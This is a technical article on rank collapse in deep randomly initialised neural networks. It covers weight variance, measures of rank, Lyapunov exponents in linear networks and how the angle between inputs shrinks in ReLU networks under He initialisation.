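# Rank collapse in deep randomly initialised networks

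## Activation matrices, rank and random initialisation

Rank collapse affects the signals in a deep neural network before any training. When a picture of a boot and a picture of a shirt each pass through a network of many layers with random weights, every layer turns each picture into a new list of numbers. With common choices of weights, the two lists grow more alike from layer to layer, until at the last layer they are nearly the same vector, up to an overall scale. The same happens to other pictures, so training has to start from a network whose output hardly depends on its input.

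The number of layers it takes for the rank to collapse depends on the variance of the random weights and on the activation function. Some architectures slow the collapse and a few prevent it. The collapse also affects the gradients used in training. Networks that start out collapsed often fail to learn, though initial rank is less closely related to final performance in some experiments than in others.

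### Layers and activation matrices

A fully connected network of width n has n neurons in each hidden layer. The n numbers that these neurons output for one input are the activations of that layer, a vector h_l for layer l, with h_0 standing for the input itself. To get from one layer to the next, the network multiplies the activations by a square matrix of weights W_l and then applies a fixed function φ to each entry:

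h_l = φ(W_l h_{l−1})

In a linear network, φ is the identity, so the L layers together multiply the input by a single matrix, the product W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network uses φ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Many layers also add a bias vector, the same for every input, before applying φ.

The activation matrix H_l has n rows and m columns, with each column holding the activations for one input in a batch of m. It follows the same recurrence as a single input's activations, H_l = φ(W_l H_{l−1}). If H_l has rank one, every column is a multiple of a single vector, so the activations for different inputs differ only by a scalar factor. Rank collapse means that H_l, after rescaling, approaches a rank-one matrix as depth grows. In a ReLU network the columns end up pointing the same way because they have no negative entries,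 while in a linear network some may point in the opposite direction along the same line.

### The size of the random weights

Weights have to start out different from one another. If all the weights in each layer were equal, the layer's n neurons would compute the same number, receive the same gradient and remain identical throughout training. H_l would have n identical rows, and so rank one, from the first layer on. Random weights make the neurons differ. The choice of the weights' variance matters greatly in a deep network, because any factor by which each layer shrinks or enlarges its signal compounds over all L layers.

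He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the weight variance that suits ReLU. If the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance v, each entry of a layer before φ acts is a sum of n products of a weight and an incoming activation x, so its variance is n·v·E[x²]. The incoming activation is the positive part of a quantity symmetric about zero, so E[x²] is half that quantity's variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n·v/2. Setting this factor to one gives v = 2/n, which together with zero biases is He initialisation. When layers have equal width, the same calculation for the backward pass shows that this choice also keeps the gradients at a steady size. The older "Xavier" rule, v = 1/n, assumes linear activations and so halves the variance at every ReLU layer. In He and colleagues' tests on ImageNet images, a 22-layer network trained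 under either rule, but a 30-layer network trained under He initialisation and stalled under Xavier.

PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, follows neither rule by default. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear*, a standard layer draws its weights uniformly from the interval [−1/√n, 1/√n]. A uniform variable on [−a, a] has variance a²/3, so v = 1/(3n), a sixth of He's value. The code can be confusing because it sets this interval by calling a function named after Kaiming He, with a setting that undoes He's factor. A reply in the forum thread *nn.Linear default weight initialisation assumes leaky relu activation* traces the default to a 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues, "Efficient Backprop", but a post in *How are layer weights and biases initialized by default?* works through the code and concludes that the default is neither LeCun's scheme nor He's. The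 variance usually attributed to LeCun is 1/n, three times the default.

Without biases, a ReLU layer at the default setting cuts the mean squared length of a signal to a sixth. The standard layer also has random biases, drawn from the same interval as the weights, which keep the signal from vanishing. With them, a mean squared length of q becomes (q + 1)/6 after one layer and converges to 1/5 over many layers. At that point, five sixths of the variance entering φ comes from the biases, which are the same for every input in the batch.

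All of these calculations concern the length of a signal, and fixing lengths leaves the angle between two signals free to change. One wide ReLU layer with He initialisation shows this. If two inputs have length one and are at right angles, each neuron receives two independent, roughly Gaussian numbers of variance 2/n, one for each input, before φ is applied. After φ each has mean 1/√(πn), so their product averages 1/(πn), and summing over the n neurons gives a dot product of 1/π. Both vectors still have length one on average, so the cosine of the angle between them has risen from 0 to about 0.32, and the angle has fallen from 90 degrees to about 71. This happens because the ReLU makes every entry non-negative, and vectors with non-negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. A linear layer with v = 1/n preserves dot products on average, and its collapse comes instead from uneven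 random stretching, which compounds with depth.

The lengths of signals and the angles between them also settle at different speeds. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) gives one equation for the length of a single signal and another for the correlation between two. In the paper's networks, which used the S-shaped tanh function, lengths settled within about 4 layers, while correlations took about 20.

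### Measures of rank

Singular values measure how close a matrix is to rank one. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. For an activation matrix H, the eigenvalues of M = HHᵀ/m are λ_i = σ_i²/m. Each λ_i is the mean squared size of the batch's activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and in a collapsed batch λ₁ accounts for nearly all of the sum of the eigenvalues.

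The exact rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. It is of little use for measuring collapse, because a square matrix with independent Gaussian entries is invertible with probability one, and multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves rank. In a linear network of constant width with such weights, the activation matrix therefore has the same exact rank at every finite depth, even when the activations lie close to a line.

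Software computes a numerical rank instead, which ignores singular values below a small fraction of the largest. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) uses PyTorch's cut-off, σ₁ × n × 10⁻⁷, which is near the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. The paper also uses a "soft rank", the number of eigenvalues λ_i above a fixed threshold. This number depends on the overall scale of the activations, so it is meaningful mainly in networks that hold the scale fixed.

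The remaining measures vary continuously and ignore scale:

- The participation ratio is r(H) = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i², or equivalently the squared trace of M divided by the sum of its squared entries.
- The stable rank is Σσ_i² / σ₁², the total squared size divided by the share of the leading direction.
- The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where the p_i are the singular values rescaled to sum to one.

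If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three give k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a softer version of rank. If one of k equal eigenvalues shrinks towards zero, the ratio falls from k towards k − 1. With eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0.5, it is 6.25/2.25, or about 2.78. Daneshmand and colleagues used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality on the non-zero eigenvalues to prove that r(H) never exceeds the exact rank.

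The term "effective rank" has two definitions. *Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) and *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compute the shares p_i from the singular values. *NeuroLens* (2026), a paper on recordings of brain activity, computes them from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are squared singular values. Squaring increases the largest value's share, so the second version is lower unless all the non-zero values are equal.

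The measures can give different values for the same matrix. Suppose a batch of four inputs in a network of width 128 has singular values 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.000001. The exact rank is 4, but the numerical rank is 3 because PyTorch's cut-off is about 10⁻⁵. The squares add up to 1.0101, which is also the stable rank, since σ₁ = 1. The fourth powers add up to 1.0001, so the participation ratio is 1.0101²/1.0001, or 1.02. The singular values themselves add up to 1.11, and their shares of that sum are about 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and nearly 0. The entropy of these shares is 0.353, so the effective rank is e^0.353, or 1.42. If the shares are computed from the squares instead, the entropy is 0.057 and the effective rank is 1.06.

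The right-hand column below gives the same measures for a full batch of 128 inputs with one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.1.

| Measure | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.000001 | 1, then 127 values of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 128 |
| Numerical rank (width 128) | 3 | 128 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 1.42 | 116 |
| Effective rank from their squares | 1.06 | 30 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 5.1 |
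| Stable rank | 1.01 | 2.3 |

The last four rows keep this order for any spectrum, because each measure gives more weight to the largest value than the measure above it does. The stable rank depends almost entirely on how much the largest singular value exceeds the others, while the effective rank from singular values can stay above 100 as long as a long tail of small values remains. Gowda and Mittal therefore report both, and they count a collapse as complete only if the stable rank is at most 1.05 and the effective rank is at most 1.5. The first spectrum meets both conditions and the second meets neither. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also warns that effective rank and participation ratio can differ in size when the tail is heavy.

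At width 128, numerical rank starts to fall only once the smallest singular values are about five orders of magnitude below the largest, by which time the stable rank may have been close to 1 for many layers. Stable rank can also approach 1 without any change in exact rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) includes the result that any square matrix of rank two or more can be multiplied by some invertible matrix to bring the stable rank of the product arbitrarily close to 1, while the exact rank stays the same. A reported rank at a given layer therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

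### Subtracting the batch mean

The matrix M above is computed without subtracting the batch mean from the activations, though many works subtract it first. For example, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes the participation ratio from the covariance of the hidden activations around their mean, whereas Daneshmand and colleagues do not centre the activations.

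Whether the mean is subtracted from the activations can reverse the conclusion about rank collapse. Suppose every activation vector in a batch is one shared vector of length 1 plus a small individual deviation, and the deviations spread evenly over ten directions perpendicular to the shared vector, with a total mean square of 0.01. The uncentred eigenvalues are 1 and ten copies of 0.001, so the participation ratio is 1.02. After the mean is subtracted, only the ten equal eigenvalues remain, so the ratio is 10. The uncentred ratio measures whether the vectors point the same way, and the centred ratio measures how many directions their differences occupy, however small those differences are.

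ReLU activations cannot be negative, so their batch mean is almost never zero, and the rank of the activation matrix can differ widely before and after centring. Everett describes the mean over inputs as a rank-one "spike" that can come to dominate the representation. Centring does not remove the collapse in a linear network, because the collapse occurs in the product of weight matrices, which acts on the differences between inputs as much as on the inputs. In the linear networks with batch normalisation that Daneshmand and colleagues analysed, the symmetry of the random weights keeps each neuron's batch mean close to zero, so centring changes little.

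The uncentred matrix is usually the relevant one for training, because the gradient of a weight matrix contains the activations themselves, not their deviations from a mean.

### The gradient of one layer

The per-sample gradient is the gradient of the loss on one input, before any averaging over the batch. For a weight matrix W_l it has a simple form, which Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, use as the starting point for their theory of gradients. Let z_l = W_l h_{l−1} be the vector that enters φ at layer l, plus any biases, and let δ_l be the derivative of the loss with respect to z_l. Backpropagation computes δ_l from the layers above, so it is a backward error signal. The gradient is then the outer product of the two vectors:

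∂E/∂W_l = δ_l h_{l−1}ᵀ

For a single input, the entry in row i and column j of a weight matrix's gradient is the error at neuron i times the activation of neuron j in the layer below. With an error of (2, −1) and an incoming activation of (3, 0, 1), the gradient has rows (6, 0, 2) and (−3, 0, −1). Each row is the activation vector multiplied by one neuron's error, so inputs with parallel activations produce parallel gradients for each neuron.

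### Earlier work and the name

Rank collapse was observed before it had that name. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks with Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the scaling that preserves the length of a typical vector. They computed the singular values of the product of all the weight matrices at width 1000 and found that, as depth grew, most became vanishingly small while a few grew very large. The typical length was preserved only because growth in a few directions offset the loss in all the others. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the training time of these networks rose with depth, while that of networks with random orthogonal weights did not depend on depth. Saxe and colleagues concluded that preserving lengths is necessary but not sufficient, and they proposed a stricter condition, "dynamical isometry",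 under which as many singular values as possible stay near one common size.

From 2016, researchers in signal-propagation theory approached the same problem by studying pairs of inputs in the limit of very wide layers. Poole and colleagues found that the variances of weights and biases divide random networks into two phases. In the ordered phase any two inputs converge, and in the chaotic phase even nearby inputs separate. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially, over a characteristic number of layers that diverges at the boundary between the phases. In their experiments on MNIST and the CIFAR-10 image set, networks trained when their depth was not much larger than that number. However, *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) reported that random ReLU networks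 lose the information that distinguishes their inputs even at the critical, length-preserving variance.

Daneshmand and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in 2020 under the name rank collapse. They studied the rank of the activation matrix for a whole batch rather than pairs of inputs, and connected that rank both to the theory of products of random matrices and to whether training succeeds.

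The term is also used for the attention layers of transformers, where the columns of the matrix are the tokens (word fragments) of one sequence rather than separate inputs. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), on networks built from attention alone, uses it in this sense. Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) found in *Homogenized Transformers* that tokens can cluster in this way even when every layer has its own independent random weights.

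## A deep linear network with Gaussian weights

The simplest network in which rank collapses has no activation function and no biases. Its final activation matrix is the input batch multiplied by every weight matrix in turn:

H_L = W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 X

Let each weight matrix W_l be n × n, with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance 1/n. These matrices are almost surely invertible, so their product almost surely has full rank at any depth. The collapse is only in the relative sizes of the product's singular values, which separate exponentially with depth until the largest exceeds all the others by orders of magnitude.

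A linear network can therefore lose the distinction between two inputs to rounding error, even though in exact arithmetic multiplying H_L by the inverses of the weight matrices would recover it in full. Suppose that the inputs differ only along a direction that the L layers multiply by s, while they multiply the most amplified direction by s₁. Single-precision arithmetic stores each number with a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the most amplified direction sets the size of the numbers. Once s/s₁ falls below that level, rounding error swamps the difference and no later layer can restore it.

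The difference becomes hard to learn from long before that. A weight w in the final layer that reads this direction adds s·w to the output, and the gradient with respect to w is also proportional to s, so one gradient step changes the output by an amount proportional to s². The learning rate has to be small enough for the leading direction, where the change is proportional to s₁². The weak direction then needs about (s₁/s)² times as many steps, which is a million times as many when s/s₁ is one thousandth. Saxe and colleagues pointed out that, in the backward pass, the transposed product also shrinks the part of an error vector that lies along weak directions, so the early layers receive almost no gradient there.

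### Lyapunov exponents

Two theorems from the 1960s describe how fast the singular values separate. Furstenberg and Kesten proved a law of large numbers for products of L independent matrices from one distribution. Under mild conditions, the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, divided by L, converges to a fixed rate as L grows. This rate depends on the distribution but not on the particular draw. Oseledets extended the result to all the singular values, each with its own rate γ_i, called a Lyapunov exponent. For large L, the i-th singular value s_i is then roughly exp(Lγ_i).

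With depth, an individual input grows or shrinks at the rate given by the largest exponent. An input chosen independently of the weights almost surely has a component along the most amplified direction. That component eventually dominates the rest, however small it is at first, so different inputs end up along the same line.

The exponents have an exact formula for Gaussian matrices. *Universal distribution of Lyapunov exponents for products of Ginibre matrices* (2014) attributes the argument behind it to Newman. The product of the k largest singular values is the greatest factor by which the network can stretch a k-dimensional volume. A Gaussian matrix has no preferred direction, so each layer multiplies the volume of any k-dimensional block by a random factor with the same distribution, whatever the earlier layers did. The logarithm of the volume is therefore a sum of L independent terms,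 and its average per layer converges to the mean of one term as L grows.

That mean follows from the columns of a single weight matrix. The first column has squared length χ²_n/n, where χ²_n is a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom. The part of the second column perpendicular to the first has squared length χ²_{n−1}/n, and each further column loses one more degree of freedom. The mean of ln χ²_k is ln 2 + ψ(k/2), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Subtracting the result for k = i − 1 from the result for k = i leaves

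γ_i = ½ [ ln(2/n) + ψ((n − i + 1)/2) ]

Newman first showed this for real Gaussian matrices, according to *On the largest Lyapunov exponent for products of Gaussian matrices* (2013). In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) derived a more general formula for products in which random gates switch off some neurons, which reduces to this one when every gate is open. They also proved that s_{i+1}/s_i tends to zero with depth for every i, so each singular value eventually becomes negligible compared with the next larger one.

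For large z, ψ(z) is close to ln z − 1/(2z). The gap between the first two exponents is therefore

γ₁ − γ₂ = ½ [ ψ(n/2) − ψ((n−1)/2) ] ≈ ½ ln(n/(n−1)) ≈ 1/(2n)

so the ratio of the second singular value to the first falls roughly as exp(−L/(2n)). Each layer narrows it by only 0.4 per cent at width 128. The same approximation gives γ_i ≈ ½ ln((n − i)/n) for all but the last few singular values, which shrink much faster. At width 128 the exponents are as follows.

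| Singular value | Exponent γ_i | Factor per layer | exp(32γ_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.0039 | 0.996 | 0.88 |
| 2nd | −0.0079 | 0.992 | 0.78 |
| 32nd | −0.144 | 0.866 | 0.010 |
| 64th | −0.347 | 0.707 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 96th | −0.693 | 0.500 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 128th | −3.06 | 0.047 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

The weights preserve squared length on average, but even the largest exponent is slightly negative because the distribution of squared lengths is skewed. Hanin and Nica (2018) proved in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* that when the depth L and width n are both large, the logarithm of a signal's squared length is approximately normal, with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n in the linear case. With L = 32 and n = 128, a typical input's squared length falls to about 0.78 of its starting value, while a minority of unusually long outputs keeps the average ratio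 at 1.

### When a product approaches rank one

The theorems of Furstenberg, Kesten and Oseledets establish that the exponents exist but not that they differ. If the first two were equal, the activation matrix might not approach rank one. To show that they differ, Daneshmand and colleagues use a theorem from a book by Philippe Bougerol, which places two conditions on the set of possible weight matrices.

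The set has to be contracting, meaning that it contains a sequence of matrices that, after rescaling, approaches a matrix of rank one. Gaussian weights meet this condition because a Gaussian draw can be arbitrarily close to any matrix, including one of rank one. Orthogonal weights fail it because all their singular values equal 1, so a linear network with such weights does not collapse.

The set must also be strongly irreducible, meaning that there is no finite collection of lines, planes or larger proper subspaces that every matrix in the set maps into itself. Daneshmand and colleagues illustrate a failure with the 2 × 2 matrix that swaps two coordinates. It sends the horizontal axis to the vertical axis and back, so it maps the pair of axes to itself, and inputs that start on different axes would never align. Gaussian weights can send a vector in any direction, so no such collection exists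 for them.

Under both conditions, every limit point of the rescaled product has rank one. This is weaker than convergence to one fixed matrix. As depth grows, the input direction that the network amplifies most stabilises, because each new layer acts on an almost collapsed signal and hardly changes which direction that is. But each new layer moves the line on which the outputs lie. Haas and colleagues observed this dependence on late layers at width 128. They compared the output directions of a whole product with those of its second half, using a correlation score that approaches 1 when the two sets match one for one. The score rose from 0.26 with 2 layers to 0.49 with 10 and 0.84 with 20.

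Daneshmand and colleagues also applied the theorem to linear networks with skip connections, which collapse too unless the random part of each layer shrinks with depth.

### The spectrum as a whole

Because γ_i ≈ ½ ln((n − i)/n), each rescaled value s_i^(2/L) is about (n − i)/n. The n rescaled values therefore lie at nearly equal intervals between 0 and 1.

Hanin and Jiang (2025), in *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices*, proved that this also holds for a broad class of non-Gaussian weights. They assume that the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n, and that their distribution before scaling has a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. The share of the values s_i^(2/L) below any threshold t then approaches t as n and L grow, regardless of their relative rates. To come within ε of the uniform distribution with high probability,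 L must exceed a constant times 1/ε², and n a constant times ln(1/ε)/ε².

Like Newman's argument, the proof starts from how the network stretches k-dimensional volumes. Without rotational symmetry, a fixed block of inputs might lie almost perpendicular to the directions that the network stretches most, and its volume would then give a poor estimate of the largest singular values. Much of the proof shows that this rarely happens. This step needs the bounded density, which stops the weights from concentrating on a few special configurations.

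Weights that can take only a few values lack a bounded density, and they can also reduce the exact rank of the activations. If every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, before scaling, a 4 × 4 weight matrix has rank one with probability 1/512. One such layer limits the activations to an exact rank of at most one in all later layers. At width 128 the probability is 2⁻¹⁶¹²⁹ per layer, so this kind of collapse matters only for very narrow networks.

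The theorem covers uniform weights, such as PyTorch's default. The default's variance of 1/(3n) multiplies every singular value by an extra 1/√3 per layer, so in a linear network without biases the activations shrink by a factor of about 4 × 10⁷ over 32 layers. This scaling does not change the ratios between singular values or the measures of rank that ignore scale.

### Depth relative to width

The uniform law describes the bulk of the singular values, whether the network is much deeper than it is wide or much wider than it is deep. Whether inputs become nearly parallel depends on the gaps between the top few singular values. The uniform law does not determine these gaps, which depend on the ratio L/n.

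The squared sine of the angle between two inputs is the squared area of the parallelogram they span, divided by the product of their squared lengths. In each Gaussian layer, the logarithm of the squared area changes on average by 2(γ₁ + γ₂), and the logarithm of each squared length by 2γ₁. The logarithm of the squared sine therefore changes on average by 2(γ₂ − γ₁), or about −1/n, per layer at every depth, not only in the limit. For two inputs that start at right angles, the geometric mean of the sine after L layers is about exp(−L/(2n)).

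The infinite-width limit misses this collapse. If n goes to infinity at fixed depth, the change per layer vanishes, so in a linear network with this weight variance the angle stays at 90 degrees however deep the network is. Collapse onto one line is an effect of finite width, and it becomes strong only when the network has about as many layers as neurons per layer. Hanin and Nica describe the same conflict between limits for an input's length, whose logarithm stops changing when width grows at fixed depth but goes to minus infinity when depth grows at fixed width. Neither limit describes a network whose depth is a moderate fraction of its width.

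Random fluctuations set a second depth threshold at a multiple of the width. On average, ln(s₁/s₂) grows by 1/(2n) per layer, reaching L/(2n) after L layers. In a single network, ln s₁ and ln s₂ each fluctuate with a variance of about L/(2n). *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) includes a proof, for complex entries, that the exponents become independent when the matrix size is fixed and the number of factors grows. If the same holds for real weights, ln(s₁/s₂) has a standard deviation of about √(L/n), which its mean exceeds once L is greater than 4n. *Recent exact and asymptotic results for products of independent random matrices* (2015) uses the same comparison, requiring the distance between neighbouring exponents to be large compared with their fluctuations before the singular values can be treated as separate.

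The most detailed results are for complex Gaussian weights, for which exact formulas exist. The gap between their leading exponents is also about 1/(2n). When depth grows much faster than width, the rescaled logarithms of the squared singular values approach the evenly spaced positions 0, −1, −2 and so on, a pattern that *Lyapunov exponents for truncated unitary and Ginibre matrices* (2021) calls "picket fence statistics". When width grows much faster than depth, *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems* (2018) finds the irregular spacing typical of eigenvalues of a single large random matrix, with a continuous family of patterns between the two extremes. Hanin and Jiang, who describe the overall picture as one global shape with many local shapes, leave open whether the local patterns are the same for other weight distributions, so the top gap of 1/(2n) is established for Gaussian weights but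 only plausible for others.

### A network of width 128 with 32 layers

Suppose n = 128 and L = 32, and the batch is 128 orthonormal inputs chosen so that X is the identity matrix. The activation matrix is then the product of the weight matrices. Its participation ratio at the input is 128, the maximum.

A recursion of two lines gives the participation ratio after L layers. Let S = HHᵀ, let T be its trace and F the sum of its squared entries, so that the ratio is T²/F. The next layer turns S into WSWᵀ. Each diagonal entry of the new matrix has mean T/n and variance 2F/n², and each off-diagonal entry has mean zero and variance F/n². Adding up the squares gives the average values after one more layer:

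F → F(1 + 1/n) + T²/n

T² → T² + 2F/n

At the start T = n and F = n. As long as L is much smaller than n, T² stays close to n², so each layer adds about n to F. After L layers F is about n(L + 1), and the participation ratio is about

r(H_L) ≈ n² / (n(L + 1)) = n/(L + 1)

For the example, this gives 128/33, or 3.9. Iterating both lines without the approximation gives averages of about 17,540 for T² and 4,890 for F, a ratio of 3.6. The ratio for a typical network should be slightly higher, around 4, because a minority of networks with an unusually large leading singular value raises the average of F. For the same reason, the ratio of the averages is a poor estimate of the typical ratio once L is comparable to n.

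Thirty-two layers reduce the participation ratio from 128 to about 4, but the outputs are still far from parallel. The geometric mean of the sine of the angle between two of them is exp(−0.126), or 0.88, which gives an angle of about 62 degrees. The participation ratio gives nearly the same angle. If the outputs had equal lengths, its reciprocal would be the mean squared cosine over all pairs, so a ratio of 4 would mean a typical cosine of about one half in magnitude, or 60 degrees. In a linear network, the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive.

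The same matrix has a numerical rank of about 56, the number of singular values above PyTorch's cut-off, which at width 128 is 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ times the largest. If every s_i were exactly exp(32γ_i), 65 singular values would exceed the cut-off. But exp(32γ₁), which is 0.88, underestimates s₁ at such a shallow depth, because the exponent describes the growth of a typical input, which lies only partly along the most amplified direction. The recursion gives a better estimate, since F is at least s₁⁴ and at most s₁²T. With the average values of F and T, s₁ lies between about 6 and 8, which raises the cut-off and lowers the count.

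Haas and colleagues derived a correction for this effect. It is a constant added to Lγ_i, and it depends on i and n but not on L. (The correction has the opposite sign in the statement of their theorem, but in their proof it increases s₁.) They tested it at width 128 on the 64 largest singular values of a 20-layer product. For s₁ at width 128 the constant is 3.06, so in a very deep network s₁ is about 21 times exp(Lγ₁). A network of 32 layers is still too shallow for the full constant to apply.

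About 50 of the 128 singular values are less than 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest, so single-precision rounding would erase differences between inputs along those directions. The 64th singular value is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times the largest, so its direction survives rounding. But by the (s₁/s)² rule, a final layer trained by gradient descent would need more than 10¹¹ times as many steps to use that direction as to use the leading one.

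The numerical rank reaches one only when s₂/s₁ falls below the cut-off. Setting exp(−L/(2n)) equal to 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ gives L = 256 × 11.27, or about 2,900 layers. Haas and colleagues' constants for the first two singular values differ by about ln 2, which halves the ratio and lowers the estimate to about 2,700. Individual networks vary widely around either figure because ln(s₁/s₂) has a standard deviation of more than 4 at that depth. The table follows the same network as it gets deeper, with all entries calculated from the exponents and corrections above.

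| Layers | L/n | Typical angle between two inputs | Numerical rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.25 | 62° | about 56 |
| 128 | 1 | 37° | about 19 |
| 640 | 5 | 5° | 4 or 5 |
| 2,700 | 21 | 0.001° | about 1 |

The inputs are almost indistinguishable in direction for two thousand layers before the numerical rank reaches one. The same calculation gives a numerical rank of one at about 800 layers for linear networks of width 32, the width at which Daneshmand and colleagues measured rank against depth.

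Real inputs start closer to rank collapse than the inputs in this example. Pixel values are non-negative, so the columns of a batch of images already point in similar directions before the first layer, and the participation ratio starts far below the batch size.

A linear network can become slow to train well before it maps its inputs close to a single line. Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that training time on MNIST rose with depth, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each depth. Their networks had at most 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, so L/n never exceeded 0.1. At L/n = 0.1, the formulas above give a typical angle of about 72 degrees between inputs that start at right angles, and a participation ratio of about 10, but the median singular value at 100 layers is about 10⁻¹⁵. The exponentially weak directions are therefore a more likely cause of the slow training than the approach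 to a single line. Saxe and colleagues gave the same explanation, noting that such directions suppress error signals. They found the slowdown modest at around 6 layers, the usual depth of large networks at the time.

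## A ReLU network with He initialisation

In a wide linear network, two inputs at right angles stay nearly at right angles until the depth becomes comparable to the width. ReLU layers reduce the angle much faster, and at any width. With He initialisation, two wide ReLU layers reduce a right angle to about 60 degrees, which takes roughly 32 linear layers of width 128.

Doubling a ReLU layer's weights doubles its outputs without changing their directions, so the angles below hold for any weight variance as long as the network has no biases. With biases, the weight variance also affects the angles, as in the next section's network.

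### The angle after one layer

Suppose the activation vectors a and b of two inputs have length one and the angle between them is θ. A neuron in the next layer with weights w receives w·a and w·b. Only the part of w in the plane of a and b affects these numbers. With Gaussian weights, this part points in a uniformly random direction, and its squared length averages 4/n, or 2/n for each of the plane's two dimensions.

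Let directions in the plane start from a, so that b lies at angle θ. If the relevant part of w has length R and direction α, the neuron receives R cos α from a and R cos(α − θ) from b. Both numbers are positive only when α lies between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of width π − θ. For any other α, the ReLU sets at least one of the two outputs to zero, and their product vanishes. The average product of the two outputs is therefore

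(4/n) · (1/2π) · ∫ cos α cos(α − θ) dα = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (πn)

where the integral runs over that arc. Summing over the n neurons gives the dot product of the two new activation vectors. He initialisation keeps their average squared length at one, and in a very wide layer neither the lengths nor the dot product fluctuate noticeably, so

cos θ_{l+1} = [sin θ_l + (π − θ_l) cos θ_l] / π

In *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Jakub and Nica (2023) credit the formula for the average product to Cho and Saul (2009).

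Writing the ReLU as φ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 shows why the angle shrinks. The linear half preserves angles on average. The absolute-value half is never negative, so it gives every activation vector a component along the direction in which all neurons are equally active. For unit-length activations this component is 1/√π, or about 0.56, whatever the input. Because they share this component, the activations of two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. The next weight matrix maps the shared component to a random direction that is the same for every input, and the next ReLU adds another shared component.

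### Iterating the map

The table follows inputs that all start at right angles to one another, in the infinite-width limit.

| Layer | Cosine | Angle | Participation ratio, 128 inputs | Variance across inputs, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° | 128 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 71° | 9.2 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 60° | 4.0 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 53° | 2.7 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 47° | 2.1 | 32% |
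| 5 | 0.74 | 43° | 1.8 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 29° | 1.3 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 18° | 1.1 | 5% |
| 32 | 0.97 | 13° | 1.05 | 2.5% |

The angle falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (Luther and Seung, 2019) shows that the map increases every cosine below 1, so the angle goes to zero. It also shows that the slope of the map is exactly 1 where the cosine is 1, which makes the approach slower than exponential.

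The rate at small angles depends on the few neurons that are active for one input and inactive for the other. According to *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026), the expected share of such neurons is θ/π, which is 7 per cent at 13 degrees. Of the remaining neurons, half are active for both inputs and pass on the whole difference between them, while half are inactive for both and pass on none of it. The factor of 2 in He's variance makes up for this loss. A neuron that is active for only one input passes on the part of the difference that lies above zero. That part is equally likely to be any fraction of the whole, so the square of the fraction averages one third, compared with one half for the other neurons.

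Weighting this deficit by the number of these neurons and by the size of the difference at each gives a fall in θ² of a fraction 2θ/(3π) per layer. The angle itself then falls by θ²/(3π), so 1/θ rises by 1/(3π) per layer and

θ_l ≈ 3π/l

when l is large. At layer 32 this estimate gives 17 degrees, still well above the 13 degrees from the exact map. The formula 3π/(l + 10) fits better at depths of a few dozen layers, because it allows for the starting angle and the higher-order terms. At infinite width, the angle would take more than 500 layers to reach one degree.

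The starting angle matters less with depth. Two inputs that start 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) apart are still 4.3 degrees apart after 32 layers, while two that start 90 degrees apart are 13 degrees apart. The ratio between the two angles has fallen from 16 to 3. With enough layers, the angle between any two distinct inputs approaches 3π/l, so it no longer reflects how similar the inputs were.

### Rank and the batch mean

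The participation ratio follows directly from the angle. For m unit-length activation vectors with the same cosine c between every pair, the trace of M is 1 and the sum of its squared entries is the mean squared cosine over all pairs, counting each vector paired with itself. This mean is c² + (1 − c²)/m, so

r(H) = 1 / (c² + (1 − c²)/m) ≈ 1/c²

for a large batch. At layer 10 the ratio is about 1.3, close to its minimum of 1, although the inputs are still 29 degrees apart. A participation ratio near 1 is therefore compatible with sizeable differences between inputs, and a classifier could in principle use them.

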